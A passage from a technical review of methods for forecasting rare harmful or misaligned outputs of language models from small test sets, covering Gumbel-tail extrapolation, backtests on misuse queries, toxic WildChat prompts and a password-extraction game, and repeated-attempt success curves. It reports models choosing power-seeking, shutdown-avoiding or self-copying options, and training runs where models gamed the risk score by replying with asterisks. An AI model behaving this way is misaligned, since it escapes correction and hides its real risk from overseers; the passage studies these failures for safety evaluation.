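They tested only aggregate risk beyond 100,000 queries. They simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries and made each forecast by combining the observed scores with the extended line for the rarest queries. When they used 1,000 queries for fitting, the mean error rose slowly, from 1.14 orders of magnitude for deployments of 10,000 queries to 1.36 for deployments of 500,000.

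However, the simulations of more than 100,000 queries contain no new queries. Each pool held only 100,000, so Jones and colleagues drew from it with replacement. A simulated deployment of 500,000 therefore repeats each query about five times. In a real deployment of that size, the riskiest query would have an 80% chance of lying outside the first 100,000. The larger simulations test how small risks add up, but they can't show whether the line still holds further into the tail. Jones and colleagues note that resampling slightly understates the true aggregate risk. This makes over-predictions look somewhat worse than they are and under-predictions look somewhat better.

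### Sampled answers and misaligned actions

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harmful help in general, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They excluded any substance for which at least one of an initial 100 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

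In this test, the line's forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Repeating the highest probability in the fit set gave an error of 0.47, so the line captured much of the increase. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the fit set and above 0.5 in the held-out set, the error was 0.15 for the line and 0.73 for the repeated value. The line predicted a value above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. Because the risk crossed 0.5 in all of them, a method that always predicted a crossing would have scored 100%.

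The misaligned-action tests used ordinary applications instead of attempts at misuse. They combined about 100,000 generated system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job, such as a sales or medical assistant, with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option. The forecast was again for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts.

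The Gumbel-tail method's mean absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. These errors are hard to compare with the much larger ones for misuse, because on some questions the misaligned option was already likely in the fit set and its probability had little room to rise. When no system prompt in the fit set had pushed the misaligned option's probability above 0.5, the Gumbel-tail error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, and the advantage over the baseline was small. On a score that combined ten questions, the Gumbel-tail method had no advantage on this measure, with a mean absolute error of 0.07 compared with 0.06 for the baseline.

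The direction of the errors still favoured the Gumbel-tail method. It under-predicted in 24% of the tests on individual questions, compared with about 90% for the baseline. It also tended to over-predict more often as the held-out size grew. With 100 system prompts for fitting, the share of under-predictions fell from 27% at a held-out size of 10,000 to 17% at 90,000.

Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for generating test queries, one cheap and one expensive. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They report that the forecasts were again slightly too high and that the excess grew with the length of the forecast, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin.

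None of the forecasts comes with an uncertainty estimate, which the paper leaves to later work. Suppose a developer forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.001. Based on the 72% figure, the outcome will probably lie between 0.0001 and 0.01, but the developer can't tell from that figure whether the forecast is an ordinary one or one that will miss by a factor of thousands.

### Prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept 85,601 distinct English prompts that are marked as toxic in the dataset. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's answer begins with a word from a list of offensive words, and computed it for six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion.

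They fitted the line to small random sets of prompts and forecast the highest probability in larger sets, repeating this 200 times for each combination of sizes. The table shows the ratio of the actual highest probability to the forecast when the line was fitted to 44 prompts. Each figure is the median over the repetitions, at the held-out size with the largest under-prediction for that model.

| Qwen3 model | Times too low | Gemma 3 model | Times too low |
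|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

The largest Gemma 3 model had the worst result, but the error didn't rise or fall steadily with model size in either family. Each figure comes from the model's own worst held-out size, so the table can't rank the models at a common held-out size. It also doesn't show that the forecasts were too low at every held-out size.

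Schwarzer and Niekum also measured errors at a fixed size, with 44 prompts for fitting and 891 held out, so R was about 20. Before any fine-tuning, the root-mean-square error was 1.1 orders of magnitude for Qwen3 0.6B, 2.1 for 1.7B, 2.6 for 4B and 1.9 for 8B.

If a forecast is always too low by a similar factor, a developer can learn that factor from past backtests and correct for it. Schwarzer and Niekum learned such a correction from 33 sets of prompts and applied it to seven others. Across twelve combinations of model size and random seed, adding a constant to the forecast reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0. Also rescaling the forecast reduced it by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3. Even the best of these corrections only halved the typical error, which means much of the error varied from one set of prompts to another.

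Their illustrated example used more data, fitting the line to the top 50 of 250 prompts and forecasting the worst of 2,050 for the 0.6B Qwen3 model. The riskiest held-out prompt had a probability of 0.032, while the forecast was about 0.0005, or 1.8 orders of magnitude lower. They chose this example for its large error, the ninth-largest under-prediction among 40 sets of prompts. Random splits of the same 2,300 prompts also gave large errors, typically 1.5 orders of magnitude across 200 splits.

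### A random split of paraphrases

Angell and colleagues tested a different kind of forecast on 309 harmful queries, each paraphrased 25 ways, for a total of 7,725 prompts. They estimated the elicitation probability of every prompt, then randomly assigned 30% of the prompts to a fit set and held out the other 70%. From the fit set, they estimated the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. The estimate is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the fraction of fit-set prompts with elicitation probabilities at or below τ. They found that these estimates closely matched the held-out results.

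This test involves very little extrapolation. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the fit set, and the method doesn't extend a tail curve. For any threshold above the highest probability in the fit set, F equals 1, so the estimated risk is zero however large n is.

The split also put paraphrases of the same query on both sides. Angell and colleagues describe a random split, with no step to keep the versions of a query together. The chance that all 25 versions of a given query fall on the same side is about one in 7,500, so in about 96% of such splits, all 309 queries would have versions on both sides. On average, seven or eight of a query's 25 versions would be in the fit set.

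The test mostly measures how well the estimate carries over to new wordings of familiar questions, although rewording a query can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test on new questions would keep all 25 versions of a query in the same set, with about 93 queries for fitting and 216 held out. The fit set would then contain about 93 independent questions instead of roughly 2,300 separate prompts, so the estimate would probably be much noisier.

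### A check against actual use

A held-out set drawn from test data can't show whether the test data resemble real use. To address this, OpenAI preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 undesirable behaviours after release. It made them by running the new model on a sample of real conversations from an earlier model and measuring how often each behaviour appeared. It then compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

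*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method was more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between models, the method was more accurate in only three of nine categories than assuming the old rate would continue. The method doesn't extrapolate into the tail, so it can't forecast failures too rare to appear in the sample. But it tests for changes in how people use a model, which the other experiments hold fixed or leave out.

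### What differs between the successes and the failures

The two studies differ most clearly in the direction of their errors. The misuse forecasts were usually too high, which may lead to unnecessary caution, while those on toxic prompts were often too low. The errors were similar in size. With 100 queries for fitting, the misuse forecasts had a mean error of 2.0 orders of magnitude, which is within the range of typical errors on toxic prompts at the fixed size (1.1 to 2.6). The extrapolation ratio doesn't explain the different results, since the forecasts on toxic prompts had large errors at ratios of 8 and 20, while Jones and colleagues forecast at ratios of 10 to 900.

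One likely reason is how far into the tail the fitted scores were. The top ten of 1,000 queries are the riskiest 1%, but the top ten of 44 prompts are the riskiest 23% and the top 50 of 250 are the riskiest 20%, so those two lines were fitted partly to fairly ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum provide some evidence for this in another experiment on the 0.6B Qwen3 model, with a similar score and a larger set of WildChat prompts. They varied the size of the fit set while still fitting the line to the ten highest scores and keeping the ratio at 10. The table gives the mean error in units of the tail's local scale, which is roughly how much the score rises when prompts become 2.7 times rarer.

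| Prompts in the fit set | Prompts held out | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | −2.53 (too low) |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | +0.35 (slightly too high) |
| 25,000 | 250,000 | +3.38 (too high) |

The same model and method thus under-predicted with a small fit set and over-predicted with a large one. The experiment in the last row drew 250,000 prompts with replacement from only about 121,000. Its held-out sets therefore lacked new extremes, as in the largest aggregate-risk simulations, and this may explain part of the over-prediction.

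The first row also shows that fitting to the top 1% of scores isn't enough. The forecast was too low on average even though the fit used the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts, as in the larger misuse tests. The mix of prompts may account for this. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance in the same way, so a thousand of them probably represent the rest fairly well. Real users write many kinds of prompt, and some of the riskiest kinds may be too rare to appear in a small fit set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's work, describes a built-in bias towards over-prediction, which the absence of a risky kind of prompt from the fit set can offset.

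They deliberately created this situation in their password game. For each password, three of the 935 test prompts belonged to a rare, much more effective kind. A random fit set of 44 misses all three about 87% of the time, while the 891 held-out prompts almost always include at least one. For the 0.6B Qwen3 model, the typical forecast error was 1.8 orders of magnitude. In one extreme split, the riskiest held-out prompt revealed the password with probability 0.38, and the forecast was ten orders of magnitude too low.

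The password game shows that a missing kind of prompt can cause severe under-prediction, but not that this caused the errors on toxic prompts. The misuse and toxic-prompt tests also differ in their models, their scores and how they summarise errors. For a more direct comparison, one could take 1,000 of the 85,601 toxic prompts, fit the ten highest scores among them for each of the eleven models, and hold out the remaining 84,601 prompts. The ratio of held-out prompts to prompts used for fitting would be about 85, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The main remaining differences would be the prompts, the models and the behaviour scored.

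## Sources of error in a straight-line tail forecast

The straight-line method usually predicted too high on the misuse queries but too low for all eleven models on real users' toxic prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum split the method's error, the forecast minus the outcome, into separate terms to show how it can err in both directions. One term is sampling noise, which tends to push the forecast up even when the tail is exactly exponential. The others depend on the shape of the tail, rare kinds of input missing from the fit set, and differences between test and deployment inputs.

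### Building up the error

A score that one input in n exceeds has depth log n (the natural logarithm), so a one-in-1,000 score has depth 6.9 and a one-in-100,000 score has depth 11.5. When scores are plotted against depth, an exponential tail is a straight line, score = μ + σ × depth. The Gumbel-tail method estimates this line from the k highest of M fit scores (usually k = 10) and evaluates it at depth log N to forecast the worst score among N inputs.

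Suppose first that the tail really is straight. The forecaster knows the fit scores but not their depths, because those depend on the unknown survival function. The method therefore assigns each score an assumed depth according to its rank. The actual depths vary from sample to sample, so the forecast misses by σξ, where

ξ = D̄ + (log N − ū) × W − D_top.

Here D̄ is the average actual depth of the k fit scores, ū is their average assumed depth, W is the slope of the fitted line divided by the true slope, and D_top is the actual depth of the highest held-out score. If every assumed depth were right, D̄ would equal ū and W would be 1. The only remaining term would be log N − D_top, which comes from chance in the held-out draw. An error in W has the largest effect far from the data, because the formula multiplies it by the distance from the fitted scores to the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum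 call σξ the rank term. Apart from the scale σ, its distribution is the same for every model.

The curvature term, C, is the error caused by a bend in the tail. The fitted line matches the tail's slope near depth log M, where the highest fit scores lie, but doesn't account for changes in slope further out. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster and faster with depth, and too high if they level off.

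The held-out set may also contain a rare, risky kind of input that the fit set happens to lack. The line then describes only the common inputs, while the worst outcome comes from the rare ones. The occupancy term, G, is the amount by which the highest rare score exceeds the highest common score, or zero if it doesn't. It can only lower the forecast relative to the outcome. Together,

forecast − outcome ≈ σξ + C − G,

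with σ now standing for the local slope of the tail at depth log M. The approximation leaves out a remainder, which is small only if the slope changes slowly with depth.

### Why the usual positions push the forecast up

A plotting position is the rule that assigns an assumed depth to each fit score. The Weibull position, which Schwarzer and Niekum infer that Jones and colleagues used, assumes that a fraction i/(M + 1) of all inputs score above the i-th highest of M fit scores. This is exactly the average fraction, but the line should be fitted to the average depth, which is different because depth is logarithmic. In some samples the highest score is far rarer than one in M, and these samples raise its average depth by more than samples with a more common highest score lower it. The table shows the result for a fit set of 1,000, along with an alternative that Gringorten derived in 1963 for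 data from a Gumbel distribution.

| Rank of the fit score | Weibull depth | Gringorten depth | Average actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.91 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 6.46 | 6.49 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.39 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.65 | 4.66 |

The Weibull rule places every score at too shallow a depth, with the largest error at the highest score. It spreads the ten scores over 2.30 units of depth, but their actual span averages 2.83, so the fitted line is too steep. Jones and colleagues make the line steeper still by fitting log survival as a function of score and then solving for the score. Unless the points lie exactly on a line, this gives a steeper rise than fitting score as a function of depth.

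For k = 10 and a large fit set, ξ averages about 0.06 + 0.32 × log R, where R = N/M is the extrapolation ratio. This average is 0.8 at R = 10, 1.5 at R = 100 and 2.3 at R = 1,000. The increase may help explain why Jones and colleagues' over-predictions grew with the length of the forecast. In the first section's worked example, σ is 0.176. If a developer fitted the ten highest of 1,000 scores from that tail and forecast the highest of 100,000, the average forecast score would correspond to an elicitation probability of 0.24, while the average actual highest score would correspond to 0.16.

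Random variation is larger than this bias. With the sample sizes used in the password game (44 prompts for fitting, 891 held out), ξ averages +1.0, but its root mean square is 3.2. Many individual forecasts would therefore be too low even if the tail were perfectly straight.

Gringorten's positions bring the average of ξ down to −0.2 at these sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive exact corrections for each k. One is to keep the Weibull positions but read the line at a shallower depth, as if forecasting for about 420 prompts instead of 891. This removes the bias and reduces the root-mean-square size from 3.2 to 2.7. No forecast that shifts and rescales along with the ten highest scores can get it below about 2.3, and part of that comes from chance in the held-out draw.

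The Weibull plotting position equals the probability that the next observation will exceed the given one, but that doesn't make it the best choice for fitting a line. *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution* (Erto and Lepore, 2014) reports that Makkonen considers it the only correct position for any distribution and any purpose because of this property, and that several others disagree. Erto and Lepore simulated samples of 5, 10 and 30 values from Gumbel and normal distributions and compared 13 rules by an average of three error measures. The Weibull rule had the largest error in every case. For 30 Gumbel values, its error was 0.088, compared with 0.045 for Gringorten's rule. These figures don't carry over directly to tail forecasts, because Erto and Lepore fitted lines to whole small samples, while a tail forecaster fits only the top of a larger one.

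### How the shape of the tail changes the error

A line drawn through the exact values of Q(100) and Q(1,000) and extended to Q(100,000) contains no noise, so its error shows the effect of shape alone. The table gives the results for six distributions of the risk score. The units differ between distributions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Distribution of scores | Line's forecast | True Q(100,000) | Forecast is |
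|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 11.5 | 11.5 | exact |
| Normal | 4.62 | 4.26 | too high |
| Log-normal | 45 | 71 | too low |
| Pareto, with shape parameter 1/3 | 21 | 46 | too low |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.017 | 1.000 | too high |
| Exponential, but one input in 10,000 scores 15 higher | 11.8 | 17.3 | too low |

The baseline that Jones and colleagues call log-normal corresponds to the normal row. In the log-normal row, the scores themselves are log-normal.

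Normal and log-normal tails both have a shape parameter of zero, so they become straighter farther into the tail, but slowly. For a log-normal distribution, increasing the fit set from a thousand to a million reduces the ratio of curvature to slope by only about a quarter. For a Pareto or uniform distribution, a larger fit set doesn't reduce this ratio at all.

The remainder also matters for the Pareto and uniform distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated forecasts from 5,000 scores to 50,000. For exponential and log-normal tails, the rank and curvature terms accounted for the mean error to within 0.05 local slopes. For the Pareto distribution, the remainder was about −0.7, almost as large as the rank term's average of +0.8. For the uniform distribution, the curvature term was +5.9 and the remainder +5.7. Because the local slope of a uniform tail at that depth is only 1/5,000, the average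 forecast was only about 0.0025 too high, though this small error put it above the maximum possible score.

They repeated the exercise with five scores computed on real WildChat conversations. The rank term again contributes +0.8 to each mean error.

| Score | Mean error, in local slopes | Part not due to the rank term |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | +1.85 | +1.06 |
| Rating by a toxicity classifier | +2.46 | +1.67 |
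| Probability of starting with an offensive word | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| How unlikely a model finds the reply, per token | +0.83 | +0.04 |
| How unlikely a model finds the whole reply | −0.66 | −1.45 |

Every row uses the same method, so the differences come mainly from the shapes of the tails. For the first three scores, Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the tail flattens beyond the range of the fit set, as it would near an upper limit. The straight line would keep rising past that limit and over-predict. They call this reverse occupancy because high scores are unexpectedly rare further out. A check with smaller and larger fit sets didn't confirm this explanation. Drawing the sets with replacement also caused some of the over-prediction. For reply length, the mean error fell from 1.85 to 0.96 when they drew without replacement.

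Splitting the error into its components is also much harder with real data than in theory. For reply length, measuring the bend over a narrow range of depths gave an estimated curvature term of −4.7, while measuring it over a wide range gave +2.5, although the total error stayed the same. A developer can use the decomposition to understand what might go wrong, but probably can't use it to determine why a particular forecast failed.

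### A rare kind of input

In the password game, much can depend on a single prompt. The rare, highly effective kind makes up 0.32% of the prompts. If a tester draws prompts independently at that rate, a fit set of 44 misses this kind in about 87% of tests (0.9968^44), and a held-out set of 891 includes it in about 94%. In about 82% of tests, the fit set misses it and the held-out set includes it.

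Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10 common prompts has at least a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the password, one in 100 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance, and the rare prompts each have a 40% chance. To isolate the effect of the rare prompts, assume that the common prompts' scores fall exactly on their line.

If the fit set has only common prompts, the line forecasts a worst-query risk of about 0.00006 among 891 prompts. This is a good forecast for common prompts, but the actual worst case is 0.4, more than 6,000 times higher. The problem can't be detected from the 44 scores, which the line fits perfectly.

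If the fit set includes one rare prompt, that prompt's score is far above the other nine used in the fit. The high score tilts the regression line steeply upwards, and the forecast jumps to 0.99. The same model and method therefore give 0.00006 in most tests and 0.99 in most of the others, and neither is close to 0.4. Averaging many such forecasts wouldn't produce a sensible estimate, and a developer with one fit set can't tell which case applies.

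A larger fit set helps once it contains enough of the rare kind of prompt. A set of about 940 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a set of about 3,100 includes ten on average. With several times more than that, the ten highest scores would usually all come from rare prompts, and the line would describe the tail that matters. Still rarer kinds would cause the same problem, and some are too rare for any backtest to contain.

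### When the inputs come from different sources

So far the fit and held-out sets have come from the same distribution. If they don't, the error gains another term,

Δ = Q_fit(N) − Q_dep(N),

the difference between the scores that one input in N exceeds in the two sources. It is negative, and the forecast tends to be too low, when deployment has the higher tail. The occupancy term is closely related. There the two sources are the same but chance keeps the rare kind out of the fit set. If the testing source never produces that kind, every fit set will lack it, and drawing more test inputs won't help.

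A developer who can bound how much the tail changes between testing and deployment can adjust the forecast for that change. Suppose that deployment inputs exceed any high score at most ten times as often as test inputs do. Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasting for 10N inputs instead of N then covers the shift. In the first section's worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.13 to 0.26. This adjustment doesn't cover the noise in the fitted line, and the developer has to justify the factor of ten from outside the test data.

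### Correcting the forecast

Changing the forecasting method can reduce only some of these errors. Fitting more scores reduces noise but also brings in more ordinary inputs, where the tail may have a different slope. Schwarzer and Niekum varied the number of scores fitted, k, from 10 to 500 on two WildChat scores. For reply length, the mean error followed the theory for a straight tail and fell to −1.5 local slopes. For the per-token measure of unlikeliness, it rose from +1.1 to +6.7. They attribute this rise to curvature.

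A generalized Pareto fit can follow a heavy or bounded tail, but it requires estimating another parameter from few data, which hurt its performance in the rainfall tests. Another option is to correct the estimator for the tail's slow approach to its limiting form. *Bias-reduced extreme quantile estimators of Weibull tail-distributions* (Diebolt, Gardes and colleagues, 2011) does this for a family of tails in which log survival falls roughly as a power of the score, and includes a procedure for choosing how many top scores to use. None of these methods can account for a kind of input that the fit set doesn't contain.

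Calibration adjusts a method's forecasts using a correction learned from past backtests, without changing the method. It works well for a steady bias. It can't help when two fit sets give the same forecast but have very different outcomes, because the correction depends only on the forecast.

The password game results fit this explanation. Calibration made the squared error about four times smaller with random splits and about twelve times smaller with the split by family, which put only the mildest prompts in the fit sets. The split by family produced much the same mismatch between the sets each time, so past errors predicted new ones better.

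### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. The shape of the tail depends on the model, so fine-tuning can alter it. At each training step, their method randomly splits a large set of inputs into a small fit set and a large held-out set, makes the straight-line forecast, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

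If the forecast is too low, training can reduce the error by making the model riskier on the fit set. In an early test without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore adjusts a score only if the adjustment would lower it.

The tests used passwords and grids that the method hadn't trained on. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. The comparison method trains directly for safety or reward and doesn't take the forecast into account.

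| Setting | Training for the forecast | Direct training | Calibration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60 | below 6 | below 6 |
| Grid with traps | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Grid with traps, calibration added | 52 | 26 | – |

The factors of 14 and 60 are for squared errors, so typical errors were about four and eight times smaller. Direct training did just as well on the grid before calibration, so the password game is stronger evidence for the new method. Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the fit set would usually miss a rare, risky kind of input, which is the problem their method targets.

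Training also made the model far safer, lowering the highest probability of a leak in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as direct training did. This makes the forecasting result harder to interpret, because compressing all the scores reduces σ and every forecast error, even if the tail is no straighter. In a later version of the game with stricter instructions, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. When Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to undo the compression, the error was about five times larger than before training. They regard this adjustment as a diagnostic, since there is no single correct way to make it. A smaller error from a compressed tail is still an improvement for the developer, but it comes from a large change to the model.

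A gentler version, for developers who want the model to stay nearly the same, lets lowered scores return towards their original values and limits changes in their spread. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the stricter password game and 3.2 on real toxic prompts, and most of the gain remained after the adjustment. On the real prompts, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 cuts the typical error by a little under half, so forecasts that were wrong by 1.5 orders of magnitude would still be wrong by about 0.8.

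This training requires scores for sets as large as the deployment being forecast, so a developer who needs only one forecast could use those scores to measure the worst case directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer must make many forecasts from small fit sets.

### Training on the measure of risk

Training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk. The model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing a password later in its reply when the score is based only on the first word. The tail of the scores would then be easy to forecast, but the forecast would no longer reflect the actual risk of failure.

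Schwarzer and Niekum's own first runs on real prompts went wrong in a related way. The penalty for changing the model covered the start of its hidden reasoning, but the risk score covered the start of its reply. Forecast errors fell in all twelve runs, and the average error across seeds was up to 200 times smaller. But the models they checked no longer gave usable answers to ordinary questions, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A model that begins every reply with an asterisk has a very low and predictable chance of beginning with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method. In the gentler runs, which applied the penalty in the right place, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

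They also audited models from the stricter password game with measurements that training hadn't used. In the first audit, they replaced the forecasting method with five others, including Gringorten's positions and a generalized Pareto fit. For all five, at both model sizes tested, the squared error was still at least 150 times smaller after training than before. The improvement therefore didn't depend on one forecasting method, though a compressed tail would make all the forecasts more accurate.

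The second audit checked for delayed leaks by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model and searching the full text for the password. The original model revealed it in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it first appeared after the opening token. Neither the trained model nor the model trained directly for safety revealed it. If the samples were independent, zero leaks in 8,064 would rule out rates above about 0.04% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 21 pairings of a password with a training run, with four replies to each prompt, so they are not independent and the true limit is higher.

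Both audits used the same kinds of prompt as the training, and in the shift experiment the model had trained on samples of the families it would later face. A new kind of attack could still produce scores far above the straightened line. Even among familiar kinds, each of the 40 held-out sets of real prompts contained at least one prompt that became riskier after the gentler training, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

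## Forecasts over repeated attempts and the choice of curve

The forecasts tested so far concern many prompts, each sent once. A developer may also want to know what happens when users send the same prompts thousands of times. To test such forecasts, researchers usually send each prompt perhaps 100 times and forecast the success rate at 1,000 or 10,000 attempts. R is then the number of attempts in the forecast divided by the number of attempts per prompt in the fit set. Much of the evidence comes from maths and coding problems, where researchers use the same methods and the "behaviour" is a correct answer.

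### How single prompts add up to a curve

It is easier to follow the unsolved share, U(k), which is the share of prompts on which none of k attempts produces the behaviour. It equals 1 minus the success rate after k attempts, so

U(k) = average over prompts of (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the prompt remains unsolved after k attempts falls exponentially with k. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. A prompt with p = 0.0001 still has a 37% chance after 10,000. The prompts that remain unsolved after k attempts are therefore mostly those with p around 1/k or smaller.

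The chance of no success in k attempts can fall much more slowly when averaged over many prompts than it does for any single prompt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts. This chance fell exponentially with k for each one, but for most models the average followed a power law. They proved that the average falls as k^(−b) at large k if the density of p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

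They suggest two reasons why such densities turn up in practice. Benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a clean power law than a messy curve. Neither reason guarantees that a developer's own prompts will have this density.

### The Beta case

The most common assumption is that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

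f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The Beta function B(α, β) in the denominator makes the total probability 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the average has an exact formula:

U(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) ≈ c × k^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. In the simplest case, α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely and U(k) = 1/(k + 1). At large k, β affects only the constant c, while α sets the rate of decline. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts when α = 0.5 and about 100 times as many when α = 0.15.

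The exponent can be the same even if p doesn't exactly follow a Beta distribution. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows this by substituting z = pk in the average. As k grows, only values of p close to zero still contribute, so any density that is approximately a constant times p^(α−1) near zero produces the same power law.

This also assumes that a tail follows a straight line. If the fraction of prompts with probabilities below x is proportional to x^α, then −log p has an exponential-like tail, which is a straight line with slope −α on a log scale. The Beta method in effect extends this line towards the most resistant prompts, whereas the Gumbel-tail method extends a line towards the riskiest ones.

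### Two other tails

The tail of −log p may also bend. Suppose the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution. For small p this is nearly a log-normal distribution, and it contains fewer extremely resistant prompts than any Beta distribution. The unsolved share then falls with an exponent that keeps rising with k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a more extreme case in which the density of p vanishes near zero as fast as exp(−c/p^a), for positive constants a and c, and the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k throughout the far tail. Schaeffer and colleagues found one model, Llama 3 8B, whose unsolved share fell faster than a power law. Every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts tested, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline.

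Third, some prompts may never produce the behaviour, for example because a filter always blocks them. If a share π of prompts has p = 0 and the rest follow a Beta distribution, the unsolved share levels off at π instead of falling towards zero.

The table compares invented examples of the three. The first has α = 0.5 and β = 16. In the second, the log-odds have a mean of −4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.7. In the third, 10% of prompts are at zero and the rest have α = 0.65 and β = 19.

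| Attempts | Unsolved, Beta | Unsolved, log-normal-type | Unsolved, Beta with 10% at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| 30 | 58.7% | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| 100 | 36.9% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

Up to 100 attempts, the three curves are never more than 1.5 percentage points apart. In a test of 150 prompts, the sampling error at 100 attempts is about 4 points, so a tester could not use the success rates to tell the curves apart. By 10,000 attempts, the unsolved share on one curve is more than 30 times that on another. The average exponent between 10 and 100 attempts is about 0.33 for all three. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, it is 0.50 for the Beta, 1.29 for the log-normal type and 0.16 for the Beta with a share at zero.

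A developer will under-predict the success rate if they assume a Beta distribution when the log-normal type is correct, and over-predict it if they ignore the share of cases whose success probability is zero. In tests of up to 10,000 attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent drifts with the number of attempts, so the results don't follow a clean power law.

### Faults in log-log regression

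The simplest way to extend the curve is to estimate the success rate at every k up to the number of attempts made, plot the results on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in this method.

The points are not independent. If a prompt succeeds in s of b attempts, the standard estimate of its success rate after k attempts is

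1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from b. The same s determines the estimate for every k. With 100 attempts, one prompt therefore contributes 100 points to the plot but only one independent observation. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the dependence, and a regression that treats the points as separate observations will seem far more certain than it should.

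The points also have unequal variances. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Taking logarithms changes the variances but doesn't make them equal. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the relative error is 30% at k = 1 and about 0.5% at k = 100. Ordinary least squares gives all these points the same weight.

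A more serious problem is that the term that dominates at small k may not dominate later. Kazdan and colleagues consider an unsolved share that is the sum of two power laws, one large but quickly falling and the other small but slowly falling. For example, take

U(k) = 0.8 × k^(−0.5) + 0.02 × k^(−0.1).

At one attempt, the second term makes up about 2% of the total. A line through the values at 1 and 100 attempts has an exponent of 0.47, and the points between them lie close to it. At 10,000 attempts the two terms are equal, and the line predicts an unsolved share of 1.0%, but the true share is 1.6%. At a million attempts it predicts 0.12%, about a fifth of the true 0.58%. Fitting the early points more precisely wouldn't help, because they mainly reflect the first term.

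*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows how two exponents can arise naturally. In its simple linear model, the distribution of small success probabilities is a sum of two power laws. One exponent is fixed, while the other grows as training reduces the model's error. The term with the smaller exponent dominates in the far tail, so further training can change which term a long-range forecast depends on.

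### Fitting the counts instead of the curve

Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution of p directly to the number of successes on each prompt. If p follows a Beta distribution and the attempts are independent, the probability of s successes in b attempts is

P(s) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β).

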